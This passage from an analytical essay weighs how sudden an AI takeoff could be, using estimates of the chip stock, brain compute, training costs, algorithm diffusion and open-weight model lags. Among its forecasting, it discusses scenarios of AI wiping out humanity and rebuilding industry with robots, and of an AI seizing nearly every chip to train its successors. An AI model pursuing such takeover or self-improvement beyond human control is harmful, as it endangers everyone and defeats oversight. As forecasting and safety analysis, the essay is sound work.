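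An Epoch AI index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the test involves 262,000 tokens of earlier text, already in memory, and about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Much of the gain came from Nvidia's move to its Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI expects smaller gains from the next generation. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, one of the newest chips delivered about half the predicted throughput.

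The index suggests that counting only operations has understated how quickly the stock of chips is gaining capacity to run AI. But it measures language models, so it can't be used to estimate how many brain-like minds would fit on a chip.

### Hundreds of millions of minds?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that almost as soon as general AI exists, there will be enough chips to run "hundreds of millions of human-level human-speed AGIs". He uses the number to answer the common reassurance that an AI would destroy itself by wiping out humanity, because it would lose the people who run the power grid and the chip factories. Byrnes thinks AIs could rebuild these industries with robots, which is easier to believe if existing chips can run a very large workforce. In 2023 he noted that this wouldn't work if every robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs. The current stock could run only 3,400 such robots.

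On arithmetic alone, the mid-2026 chip stock is at the bottom of Byrnes's range if running a brain takes 1e14 FLOP/s. If it takes 1e15, the stock falls short of the range by at least a factor of ten.

But his prediction is about the time when general AI arrives, and he put the new paradigm 5 to 25 years after June 2025. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year until mid-2030, the early end of that range, it will reach about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation, that would match 4 billion brains at 1e14 FLOP/s each, 400 million at 1e15 or 4 million at 1e17. So the claim could hold even if Byrnes has underestimated the brain's compute tenfold, as long as chip sales keep growing and memory doesn't run short. If Dalrymple is right, the chips would fall short by a factor of at least 25 in mid-2030.

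Sales may not keep growing at that pace. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the rate has since fallen to 2.5-fold.

### Busy and unsuitable chips

Chips in data centres are already in use, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The inventor of a new algorithm would own few of the chips, since five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Anyone who wanted to run 100 million minds would have to persuade those companies or outbid their other customers, and the price of chips would rise.

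How much chip prices matter again depends on the brain's computing rate. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $25,000, or about 71 cents an hour if it lasts four years. At 30% utilisation, one H100 could run three minds at 1e14 FLOP/s, for 24 cents an hour each. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the chips for one mind would cost $2.40 an hour. Servers, buildings and electricity would add to this, but a mind with a good engineer's skills would be worth the money even if chips cost ten times as much. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the chips for one mind would cost about $240 an hour before any price rise, and most employers would keep hiring people.

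If Byrnes is right about the brain, high prices would therefore do little to stop owners from switching their chips to brain-like AI. Owners would switch the most valuable work first, and the rest as contracts and software allowed.

A second problem is that AI chips are built for dense arithmetic, while the brain's wiring is sparse. If a dense copy of that wiring needs 1e17 FLOP/s, as one commenter estimated, the current stock could run only 100,000 minds. Byrnes expects programmers to avoid this by writing the algorithm in a form that suits the hardware. However, his figure of 1e14 FLOP/s applies after engineers have spent about three years improving the method. If the first working version needed 1,000 times as much computation, the stock would run 100,000 minds at first, and the number would rise as the code improved.

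Byrnes anticipates the objection that the first general AI will barely run on the world's largest cluster. He replies that researchers experiment far more on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or university group might find the algorithm and bring it to human level on whatever hardware it has. This is plausible if the method needs little compute from the beginning, but the argument doesn't show that the first version would need so little.

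The number of brains is also a poor measure of how much work the minds could do. Running 100 million minds at human speed takes as many operations per second as running a million minds that think 100 times faster. The fast minds would finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner, but they would be harder to run. If a mind stores 10 gigabytes and reads all of it 100 times a second at human speed, a version 100 times faster would have to read it 10,000 times a second, which would take the full memory bandwidth of about 30 H100s.

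The count is an underestimate in one respect, because trained systems can be copied. It takes two decades to raise an engineer, and most engineers are not exceptional, whereas every copy of a trained system could be as good as the best one. But the copies would make the same mistakes. And 100 million workers would not solve one problem 100 million times faster than a single worker, because some steps have to wait for others and many require physical experiments.

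### The compute overhang

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang" in a 2012 paper on how AI might overtake human intelligence. In their scenario, computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence stays out of reach. Once somebody writes it, AIs can copy themselves across plentiful cheap hardware until they outnumber people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gives a "hardware overhang" as one reason a takeoff might be fast. In both versions, a harder software problem makes the eventual jump larger, because more hardware accumulates before the problem is solved.

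Altman argued from this in 2023 that if general AI came sooner, countries and companies could coordinate more easily, and takeoff would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Byrnes agrees that more chips in more hands would make AI harder to govern and let it spread faster, but he argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that it is far too late to prevent this by building general AI sooner.

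The chip stock of early 2024, the nearest date to Altman's remarks with a comparable count, provides a check on Byrnes's reply. At 30% utilisation, 2.5 million H100-equivalents could match 7.5 million brains at 1e14 FLOP/s per brain. If those brains had von Neumann's scientific ability, as Byrnes supposes, the overhang was already enormous, and his reply is strong. At 1e17 FLOP/s per brain, the same chips could match only 7,500 brains. The stock has since grown almost 14-fold, so on that estimate most of today's overhang appeared after Altman spoke, and an earlier arrival would have meant a smaller overhang.

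Altman's argument is also in tension with OpenAI's own growth. Worry about an overhang is a reason to build AI sooner, but it is also a reason to buy fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

### Would a pause make the overhang larger?

People use the same reasoning to argue against a pause in AI training. If developers stop training for two years while chip sales keep growing at the present rate, the stock of chips will be about six times as large when training resumes.

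Without a pause, the same chips would have existed on the same date, along with more advanced models. A pause enlarges the overhang only if it delays the discovery of the new algorithm by more than it delays the chips.

For language models, a pause might well lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, so after a two-year pause developers could go straight to runs 25 times as large. A rule that let them increase the size of their runs only gradually would prevent the jump.

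Byrnes expects researchers experimenting with small models to discover the algorithm for brain-like AI, so a pause on large training runs wouldn't stop them. If the pause also reduced spending on chips, they would make the discovery at the same time but with fewer chips available, which would make the hardware overhang smaller. A pause could still make things worse by pushing talented researchers from language models into brain-like AI, leading to an earlier discovery, though fewer chips would exist at that point.

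It is hard to predict how a pause would affect chip sales. Satariano and colleagues attribute the boom in data centres largely to the belief that whoever has the most computing power will create the most advanced AI. A ban on training better models would remove much of that motive. But customers already want more tokens than suppliers can produce, so companies might keep buying chips to run the models they have.

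A pause that also covered chip production would stop the stock of chips from growing, but the stock would take years to shrink. At recent growth rates, about 85% of the computing power in place in mid-2026 is less than two years old, and Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the chips that remained would still be enough to run tens of millions of minds.

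## Would cheap training make takeoff sudden?

Training can become cheap without causing sudden change. Karpathy's nanochat made it about 600 times cheaper to match GPT-2, but GPT-2 was seven years old by then, and large companies had already used it and replaced it with better models.

Byrnes's scenario combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: the finished method needs little compute to train; researchers discover its missing principles late and close together, so it looks unimportant until shortly before it works; and very little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. If only the claim about compute is true, clumsy versions that need far more compute could still arrive years before the efficient one, as happened with GPT-2. If only the other two are true, takeoff could be abrupt but confined to companies with huge clusters.

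### Thirty person-years

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is 0 to 30 person-years of research away from the point when the new method first does something impressive that LLMs can't do and many people come to see it as a path to general AI. Fifteen researchers would complete 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for calendar time. His lower limit is zero because a single training run might pass both milestones in the same week.

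Before that, he expects the method to be about as prominent as probabilistic programming is now, with a few niche uses and some enthusiasts. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that works things out far better and faster than people, even if it doesn't already know everything. It might, for example, need to spend a day reading about cryptocurrency before it surpassed the experts.

His main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. He compares it to causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework for it. If one learning algorithm produces most of intelligence, a system that has the algorithm needs little else to be intelligent.

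Byrnes also thinks a brain-like system would not spend long being useful but limited. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human text, and he expects that imitation to keep them near what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, a grammatical language that children created without having one to copy, and to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little. A brain-like AI that reached human level could similarly improve through more neurons, higher speed, more training, or copies that pool what they learn.

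Cheap, quick experiments would help researchers at every stage. They also would not need to sell an early version to pay for a bigger cluster, so Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have released anything, and perhaps before they have made much use of earlier versions themselves.

If they get stuck, they can turn to 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang". Nobody can make much use of these papers now, but he thinks they would become a reference manual once somebody understood the broad outline.

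Christiano has argued that AI could gain advantages like speed and copying before it reaches human level, which would make up for its other weaknesses and make takeoff more gradual. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff requires a bottleneck that lets a brain-like algorithm do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. His argument is weak because nobody has discovered the algorithm yet, so nobody is in a good position to list its bottlenecks.

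Byrnes found some more support in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which discusses whether machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best possible efficiency or need thousands of person-years of small improvements to reach it. Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, took an extreme form of the first view in 2018. He thought 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and general software of 2017, could come close to that year's best machine learning in about three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper limit. Byrnes thinks the small gains in the core algorithms of LLMs since 2018 favour the same view, but he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

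### Two routes to the same speed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a simple formula for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Progress is fast if optimisation power is very high or recalcitrance is low.

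Byrnes says that AI 2027, a detailed forecast based on LLMs, puts the research needed to cross the same gap in capability at millions of person-years. Doing 3 million person-years of research in one year would take the equivalent of 3 million researchers. No company could hire that many, so in the forecast AI systems do the research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. In the formula, recalcitrance is high and rising, but optimisation power rises faster.

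Byrnes expects a takeoff of similar length because he thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, is low. Thirty people could finish 30 person-years of research in a year without any help from AI. He accepts that AI might take over the research near the end, but thinks this would only shorten an already short period. In his view, a system good enough to transform AI research would already be good at nearly everything else.

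The two forecasts therefore fail under different conditions. If automated researchers are less productive than expected, AI 2027's takeoff slows, but Byrnes's hardly changes. If brain-like AI needs 30,000 person-years of refinement instead of 30, a small team would take centuries, and Byrnes's forecast would need a large number of AI researchers, which it currently does not rely on.

### Would weaker versions come first?

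Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects someone to automate much of AI research on a big cluster before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, he accepts that the brain's methods may be far more efficient than today's AI methods, but doubts that anyone will go straight from having none of them to having all of them.

Greenblatt supposes that an early version of a brain-like learning method might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. If the finished method takes 2e22 FLOP, as Byrnes estimates, a version 1,000 times less efficient would take 2e25 FLOP, the same as GPT-4. Several companies could afford that today. If the finished method needs this little compute, companies can also afford its inefficient early versions, which is a reason to expect those versions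 sooner.

Greenblatt thinks getting from there to the brain's efficiency would take a while. If efficiency tripled each year, a 1,000-fold gain would take a little over six years. Achieving that gain within Byrnes's two years would require efficiency to rise about 32-fold a year.

Byrnes would put most of that climb before the period he is timing, while the algorithm is still obscure. That could happen if early versions look so unpromising that no company tries them at scale. But if a small version shows any sign of a new ability, a company with spare chips has an obvious reason to try a large one.

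#### Mixing in imitation

Early versions could also use LLM-style training. Greenblatt suggests combining a new architecture with something like 1e26 FLOP of imitation training on the best human data. The hybrid would be useful sooner than the new method alone, and it would fit more smoothly into existing trends.

Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. He imagines a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. She would then parrot Bob when she doesn't understand him, instead of noticing her confusion and asking what he means. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from other people's behaviour, whatever one calls the process, and that engineers only have to find some way to use the data.

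Greenblatt's argument is stronger. The thought experiment shows that compulsive copying would harm a good learner, but developers could start with imitation and switch to other training later. The original AlphaGo started by imitating human games and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and became much stronger, appeared the following year.

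#### One missing piece or twenty

Another commenter on the essay argues that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once. If there are 20, researchers might find a few and build an expensive or mediocre general AI, then spend years looking for the rest.

A third commenter replies that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but somebody who copied a modern engine part by part might have nothing that ran until the last part was in place. Byrnes similarly says that several parts of the brain are essential, and that a system without them wouldn't be impressive. He doubts that developers could gain much by adding individual parts to an LLM, since they already use the ones they know about, such as learning from feedback.

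The right comparison depends on how researchers find the method. If they copy the brain, they may not have anything useful until they add the last component. Researchers who search by experiment will tend to keep whatever improves their results, as evolution did, so they will produce useful intermediate versions.

#### How much compute separates a good player from a superhuman one?

Greenblatt also questions how quickly AlphaZero passed through the human range. He measures skill in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities are spread. A Go player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players. The best player in the world, out of perhaps 100,000 to 1 million, is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt calls a program strongly superhuman if it is three standard deviations above the best human, or 7.5 above the median.

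Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best. Greenblatt estimates that this was a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for slightly less than three times the compute, or about four for each tenfold increase. That rate is probably too high, because the final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. His final estimate is two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 per tenfold increase at the point where it matches top humans.

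Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one means gaining 5.5 standard deviations. Dividing 5.5 by the gain per tenfold increase gives the number of tenfold increases required. At four it is 1.4, or 24 times the compute, and at two it is 2.75, or 560 times. (Greenblatt rounds the range to 30 to 300 times.)

The table applies these rates to brain-like AI, assuming that Byrnes's 2e22 FLOP produces a mind two standard deviations above the median. As before, it assumes ten H100s running at 40% of full speed.

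| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Extra compute | Total FLOP | Time on ten H100s | Share of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 4.7e23 | 4 years | 0.1% |
| 2 | 560 times | 1.1e25 | 90 years | 2% |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 7.7e26 | 6,000 years | 150% |

A small team could not cross the human range by training longer alone. It would need better algorithms, or would have to rely on the speed and number of its minds, and ten H100s can run only about 40 minds at 1e14 FLOP/s each. A company able to train Grok 4 could cross the range almost immediately at the two faster rates, but at the slowest it would need a training run 1.5 times the size of Grok 4's. So if training takes as little compute as Byrnes thinks, crossing the human range could be sudden, but mainly for an organisation that already has a large cluster.

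Byrnes answers the Go example by comparing LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played fairly well, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. On this view, LLMs can already do the things that would have made a weak brain-like system impressive, so people will pay little attention to one until it overtakes LLMs. Greenblatt points out that the comparison suggests a different future from the one Byrnes describes. LLMs would first automate a large part of human work, and then a new method would use vast amounts of compute to beat the best humans over a year or two.

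#### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt puts the probability of the most extreme scenario at about 3%. In it, a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. His estimate excludes cases where the larger groups are deliberately holding back. He thinks the probability may be slightly higher, because some people he respects consider the scenario more likely.

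Greenblatt thinks a weaker kind of surprise is more plausible. He gives a 10% chance that some discovery will cause a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that this will happen before extremely powerful superintelligence. He also notes that people who expected a gradual takeoff predicted huge investment in AI along the way, while those who expected a sudden one made no particular prediction. He counts the investment that followed as about two-to-one evidence for the gradual view, which would barely change the mind of someone as confident as Byrnes.

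### Is there room above the brain?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argues against the more extreme idea that an AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude within days or hours. He argues that brains are already close to the best practical design. Evolution has tested neural circuits for half a billion years and reached similar solutions in distant lineages, and researchers have since rediscovered the same ones. A far better algorithm would have to be very different from anything evolution or researchers have found. He compares this with video games, where programmers learned to get nearly all the available performance from each new console within a few years.

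If software offers little, a sudden takeoff has to come from seizing more chips. Cannell assumes that training a human-level AI takes 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP and that each further level takes ten times as much as the last. In 2023, he counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs in the world, which could perform about 6e26 FLOP in a week. If human level takes 1e26 FLOP, a week on all of those GPUs wouldn't be enough to train the next level. If it takes 1e24, they could train two further levels in a week and get about halfway through a third.

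The stock of chips is now about 34 times as large and could perform 2e28 FLOP in a week at full speed. That is enough for two further levels starting from 1e26 FLOP, or five starting from Byrnes's 2e22. An AI would still have to gain control of nearly every chip in the world and make them train together efficiently, which Cannell considers unlikely.

The dispute over brain efficiency mostly concerned energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, argued that physics sets a far lower minimum than Cannell claimed. Cannell had put the energy needed for one 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts, assuming analog signals like the brain's. A digital circuit could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving a bit along a wire. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional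 computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, and that nobody knows whether the alternatives will ever be practical.

The results of a small prize contest on the question went against Cannell's physics. One entrant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable could carry information using about a two-hundredth of the energy that Cannell had called a theoretical minimum. Byrnes was one of the three named winners, for his analysis of wires. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser had given a talk on Cannell's ideas but came away "much more skeptical" of them.

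None of this settles how sudden a takeoff would be, because that depends on how much the algorithms can improve. In the discussion of DaemonicSigil's reply, Cannell called his case about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. Byrnes's argument also requires only that existing AI be much less efficient than a brain, so that catching up produces a jump, and not that AI compute more efficiently than a brain. Cannell's argument counts against Byrnes's only if machine learning has already caught up.

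Cannell says his analysis doesn't rule out some forms of sudden takeoff, especially if matching the brain takes compute at or below the bottom of his range. Byrnes's figure is one-fiftieth of that minimum. If the low-compute claim is right, one of the main arguments against a sudden takeoff becomes much weaker, though the claim doesn't show that takeoff will be sudden.

### Smooth models and sudden inputs

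A gradual takeoff could still be fast. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) describes a model he built for Open Philanthropy, in which AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. He predicts it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

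The new method in Byrnes's forecast can be treated as a sudden change in one of the inputs to Davidson's model. Greenblatt equates two years of recent AI progress with a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms. At that rate, a method that suddenly made training 1,000 times as efficient would be equal to about 2.3 years of progress. A company that applied it on an existing cluster might cross most of Davidson's three-year gap at once. Takeoff would be abrupt even if capabilities rose smoothly with inputs, because the input itself had jumped. Davidson's model is therefore good evidence against Byrnes's forecast only if algorithms will keep improving in small steps.

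#### Methods that work only at scale

The size of the step may depend on how much compute the experiment uses. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* builds on a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most of the gain in training efficiency came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, such as the transformer.

If a brain-like method behaved like this, small experiments would understate its value. Researchers might overlook it for years while clusters grew, and the jump would be larger when somebody tried it at scale. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that saves a factor of 3 if someone discovers it today but 100 if they discover it later, when training runs are larger.

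If a method's advantage depends on scale, a sudden takeoff is more plausible and a discovery on ten H100s is less plausible. Such a method is easier to recognise in large runs, where even a poor implementation clearly beats the old approach. A small team could find a method whose advantage was already obvious in toy models, but thousands of other researchers could also have noticed it, probably early.

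#### Would experiments run short of compute?

Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Automated researchers could produce ideas much faster than people do, but they would still need compute to test them.

Training efficiency would have improved much more slowly if compute had been held fixed. According to Forethought, the work of Gundlach and colleagues implies a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, but only a 155-fold gain for anyone limited to 1e18 FLOP throughout. With that limit, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the 155-fold gain would have come from the switch to transformers. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes that software improvements alone would probably level off after a modest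 gain, and that takeoff would then have to wait until many more chips were available.

Forethought thinks the same history could support the opposite conclusion. If larger runs make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, past progress is a poor guide to what automated researchers would find at today's scale or beyond. An explosion that began after runs reached 1e32 FLOP might use many methods that are useless at 1e27. The evidence also comes mostly from models' accuracy at predicting text, and nobody has measured scale-dependence as carefully for the later training that teaches models to reason.

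A compute shortage would matter less in Byrnes's scenario because each experiment needs so little compute. But a team with ten H100s could fit only about 13 full training runs into his two years, so a shortage could still hold the team back if the algorithm needs much tuning.

### Could AI make the discovery?

In 2025 Byrnes expected people to find the new paradigm, with LLMs helping only as tools, like search engines and programming libraries. Developments in 2026 make that view harder to defend.

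In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these two figures, and people still supervise the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities.

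The companies are describing their own products, and other evidence is less impressive. Help Net Security reported that, in OpenAI's measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

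In these results, AI agents look weakest at judging whether an unfamiliar idea is any good, and discovering how the brain learns would test that ability. But the search also involves reading a vast literature, turning vague theories into code and running thousands of small experiments, and agents already do much of that kind of work. It is now more plausible than in 2025 that AI will make the discovery, or at least do much of the work behind it.

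Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure he would care if LLMs found the new paradigm, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But it would change his forecast, in which superintelligence appears in a world much like today's. AI capable of discovering the brain's learning principles would probably have transformed research and much of the economy first. Once the method existed, the same AI could do a good part of the remaining 30 person-years of work. People would have more warning, but less time between the discovery and superintelligence.

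## Who could build general AI if training were cheap?

A training run of 2e22 FLOP, the amount Byrnes expects a human-level AI to need, would cost about $42,000 on rented chips. This assumes that an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, so each dollar buys about 5e17 FLOP. Rental prices vary by supplier, and every cost in the table is proportional to the rental price.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | H100-hours | One run | A hundred runs |
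|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e22 | Byrnes's estimate | 14,000 | $42,000 | $4.2 million |
| 3e23 | GPT-3, or 20 years of a brain at 5e14 FLOP/s | 210,000 | $625,000 | $63 million |
| 1e25 | The top of Cannell's range for an upbringing | 6.9 million | $21 million | $2.1 billion |

In 2025 a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated the cost of 3e23 FLOP at about $200,000, a third of the figure in the table. That estimate requires renting H100s at 96 cents an hour, or just under $2 if the training uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed. The commenter expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 within five years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a roughly similar trend, in which the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. It also notes that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020.

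Many individuals could pay $42,000 from savings, and a university laboratory or a criminal gang could also afford it. A funded start-up or a large research grant could cover $625,000. Only governments, large companies, very rich people and the better-funded start-ups could pay $21 million.

### Tens of thousands of actors

Byrnes guesses that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once somebody has developed the method and others know it. He offers no calculation. If cost were the only barrier, the number would be far higher, since millions of people could afford $42,000. For his guess to be right, other barriers would have to exclude most of them.

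Builders would still need skill. Pilz and colleagues point out that splitting a training run across a large cluster is a hard engineering problem that takes talented researchers. Ten H100s fit in two servers, so a small group would avoid most of that work. But it would still have to get an unfamiliar algorithm running properly, and at first very few people would have experience with that.

The AI would also need something to learn from. A child learns from real people and objects, but they can't be sped up for an AI that trains 100 times faster. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) notes that real robots are expensive to learn with because they wear out, break and need resetting, and that simulations cost money to build. A crude virtual world takes little compute to run. By Sempere's figure for Minecraft, 20 years of play would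 take 3e20 FLOP, less than 2% of Byrnes's training run. But nobody knows whether a game of that kind, plus books and videos, would be enough for an AI to become as competent as an adult. If training takes a much richer world or patient human teachers, small groups might have to wait until somebody released a suitable training environment.

Text would be less of an obstacle, since anyone can download as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up.

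Inventing the method costs far more than copying it because the inventor has to pay for more failed experiments. A group still looking for the method might need the equivalent of a hundred full runs, which would cost $63 million in total at 3e23 FLOP each. Once somebody publishes a working method, another group might need only two or three runs. Many more actors could therefore copy the method than find it.

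If the recipe were public, tens of thousands of actors could plausibly build general AI at 2e22 FLOP, and probably at 3e23 FLOP too. The world has tens of thousands of universities, many with people who can train neural networks. At 1e25 FLOP, a few thousand actors at most seems more likely. As long as the method stays secret, there might be only one actor who can do it.

### How an algorithm spreads

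Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. If he is right, the central ideas might be public before anyone, including the researchers, realises how powerful they are.

Large companies are more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees move to other companies.

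Outsiders can also steal what companies won't publish, and a training method would probably be easier to steal than a trained system's parameters. The commenter who priced 3e23 FLOP thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of how LLMs work. Thirty pages come to perhaps 100 kilobytes, a millionth of the 100 gigabytes that Byrnes allows for an adult's knowledge. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 28 hours to copy 100 gigabytes, and a security team might notice. Copying the guide would take a tenth of a second, and an engineer who understood it could remember it without copying any files.

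Stolen parameters are more useful at first than a stolen training method, because the thief gets a finished system and needs only enough chips to run it. A thief with the method must still train a system, which protects the owner if training costs $1 billion but hardly at all if it costs $42,000. At the lower cost, the thief could also train larger or better versions.

However, the commenter brought up the 30-page guide to argue against Byrnes. LLMs have a fairly simple core, but developers took many years to turn it into today's models. A short description of brain-like learning might similarly leave out hundreds of practical details, and the expertise of the people who knew them would be harder to copy than the document.

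Rivals could also rediscover the method without a leak. Once one group demonstrates a new ability, everyone else knows it is possible, and earlier publications by that group's researchers may show where to look. Rivals can read the neuroscience literature too.

Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would be possible only if a group far ahead of the rest kept its work very secret, and that the slowdown would gain months at best. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the restrictions failed to stop it from spreading, and courts later struck them down as unconstitutional.

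### More access and a longer lead

Cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Tucker and colleagues described this for methods that need less data, and Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to money:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Either improvement has an "access effect" (a given performance costs less) and a "performance effect" (a given sum buys more performance). As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

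Suppose three developers have training budgets of $1 billion, $21 million and $42,000. At the prices above, they can afford 5e26, 1e25 and 2e22 FLOP. If a dangerous ability takes 1e26 FLOP to train, only the richest developer can produce it. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let the second developer produce it too, and a 5,000-fold gain would let the third. By then, the richest could afford 25,000 times the compute the ability requires.

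How much that lead matters depends on how much extra compute improves an AI. At Greenblatt's rates of 1.2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, 25,000 times the compute would put the richest developer's AI about 5 to 18 standard deviations ahead of the poorest's. Nobody has tested those rates over such a wide range.

A lead is worth little where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one hardly helps. But in trading or litigation, being slightly better than an opponent can decide who wins. Large companies may also earn more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues give the example that software that raises user engagement by 5% is worth most to the company with the most users.

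The model also roughly estimates how long others take to catch up. If training efficiency triples each year and the price of computation halves every two years, a dollar buys about 4.2 times as much effective compute each year. A developer with a budget 25,000 times smaller then reaches the same ability about seven years later (ln(25,000) / ln(4.2)). Pilz and colleagues think how well society can limit the harm depends on this interval, during which only a few developers have the ability and others can prepare for its spread. A method that suddenly made training 25,000 times as efficient could eliminate the interval for everyone who knew the method.

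Their model assumes at first that every developer gets each improvement at the same time. Without this assumption, they expect large companies to benefit most, because those companies employ many of the best researchers and can keep their discoveries private. Byrnes expects a small group to make the discovery, which would put that group ahead of the large companies for a while. If a large company then learned the method, it could train a far bigger system within weeks.

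### What open models show

Most people who run a powerful model on their own machines today downloaded it rather than training it themselves. They use open-weight models, whose developers have released the parameters. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index of general capability, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

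Government testers have found similar delays. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

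The gap may not be closing steadily, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on its own cyber index. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the two government institutes but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

A new method might not follow this pattern, because these delays depend mostly on how soon a well-funded company trains a comparable model and gives it away. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8e24 FLOP to train, which would cost about $12 million at the prices above. Only a few companies train and release such models, and if they stopped, most users could not train replacements. If training cost $42,000, users would not depend on these companies.

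Open-weight developers start from widely known techniques and can train on the output of closed models. They would have neither advantage if the new method were secret and unlike current ones, so they might fall years behind. If the inventors published the method, the delay could be a few weeks.

### Could the leaders protect everyone else?

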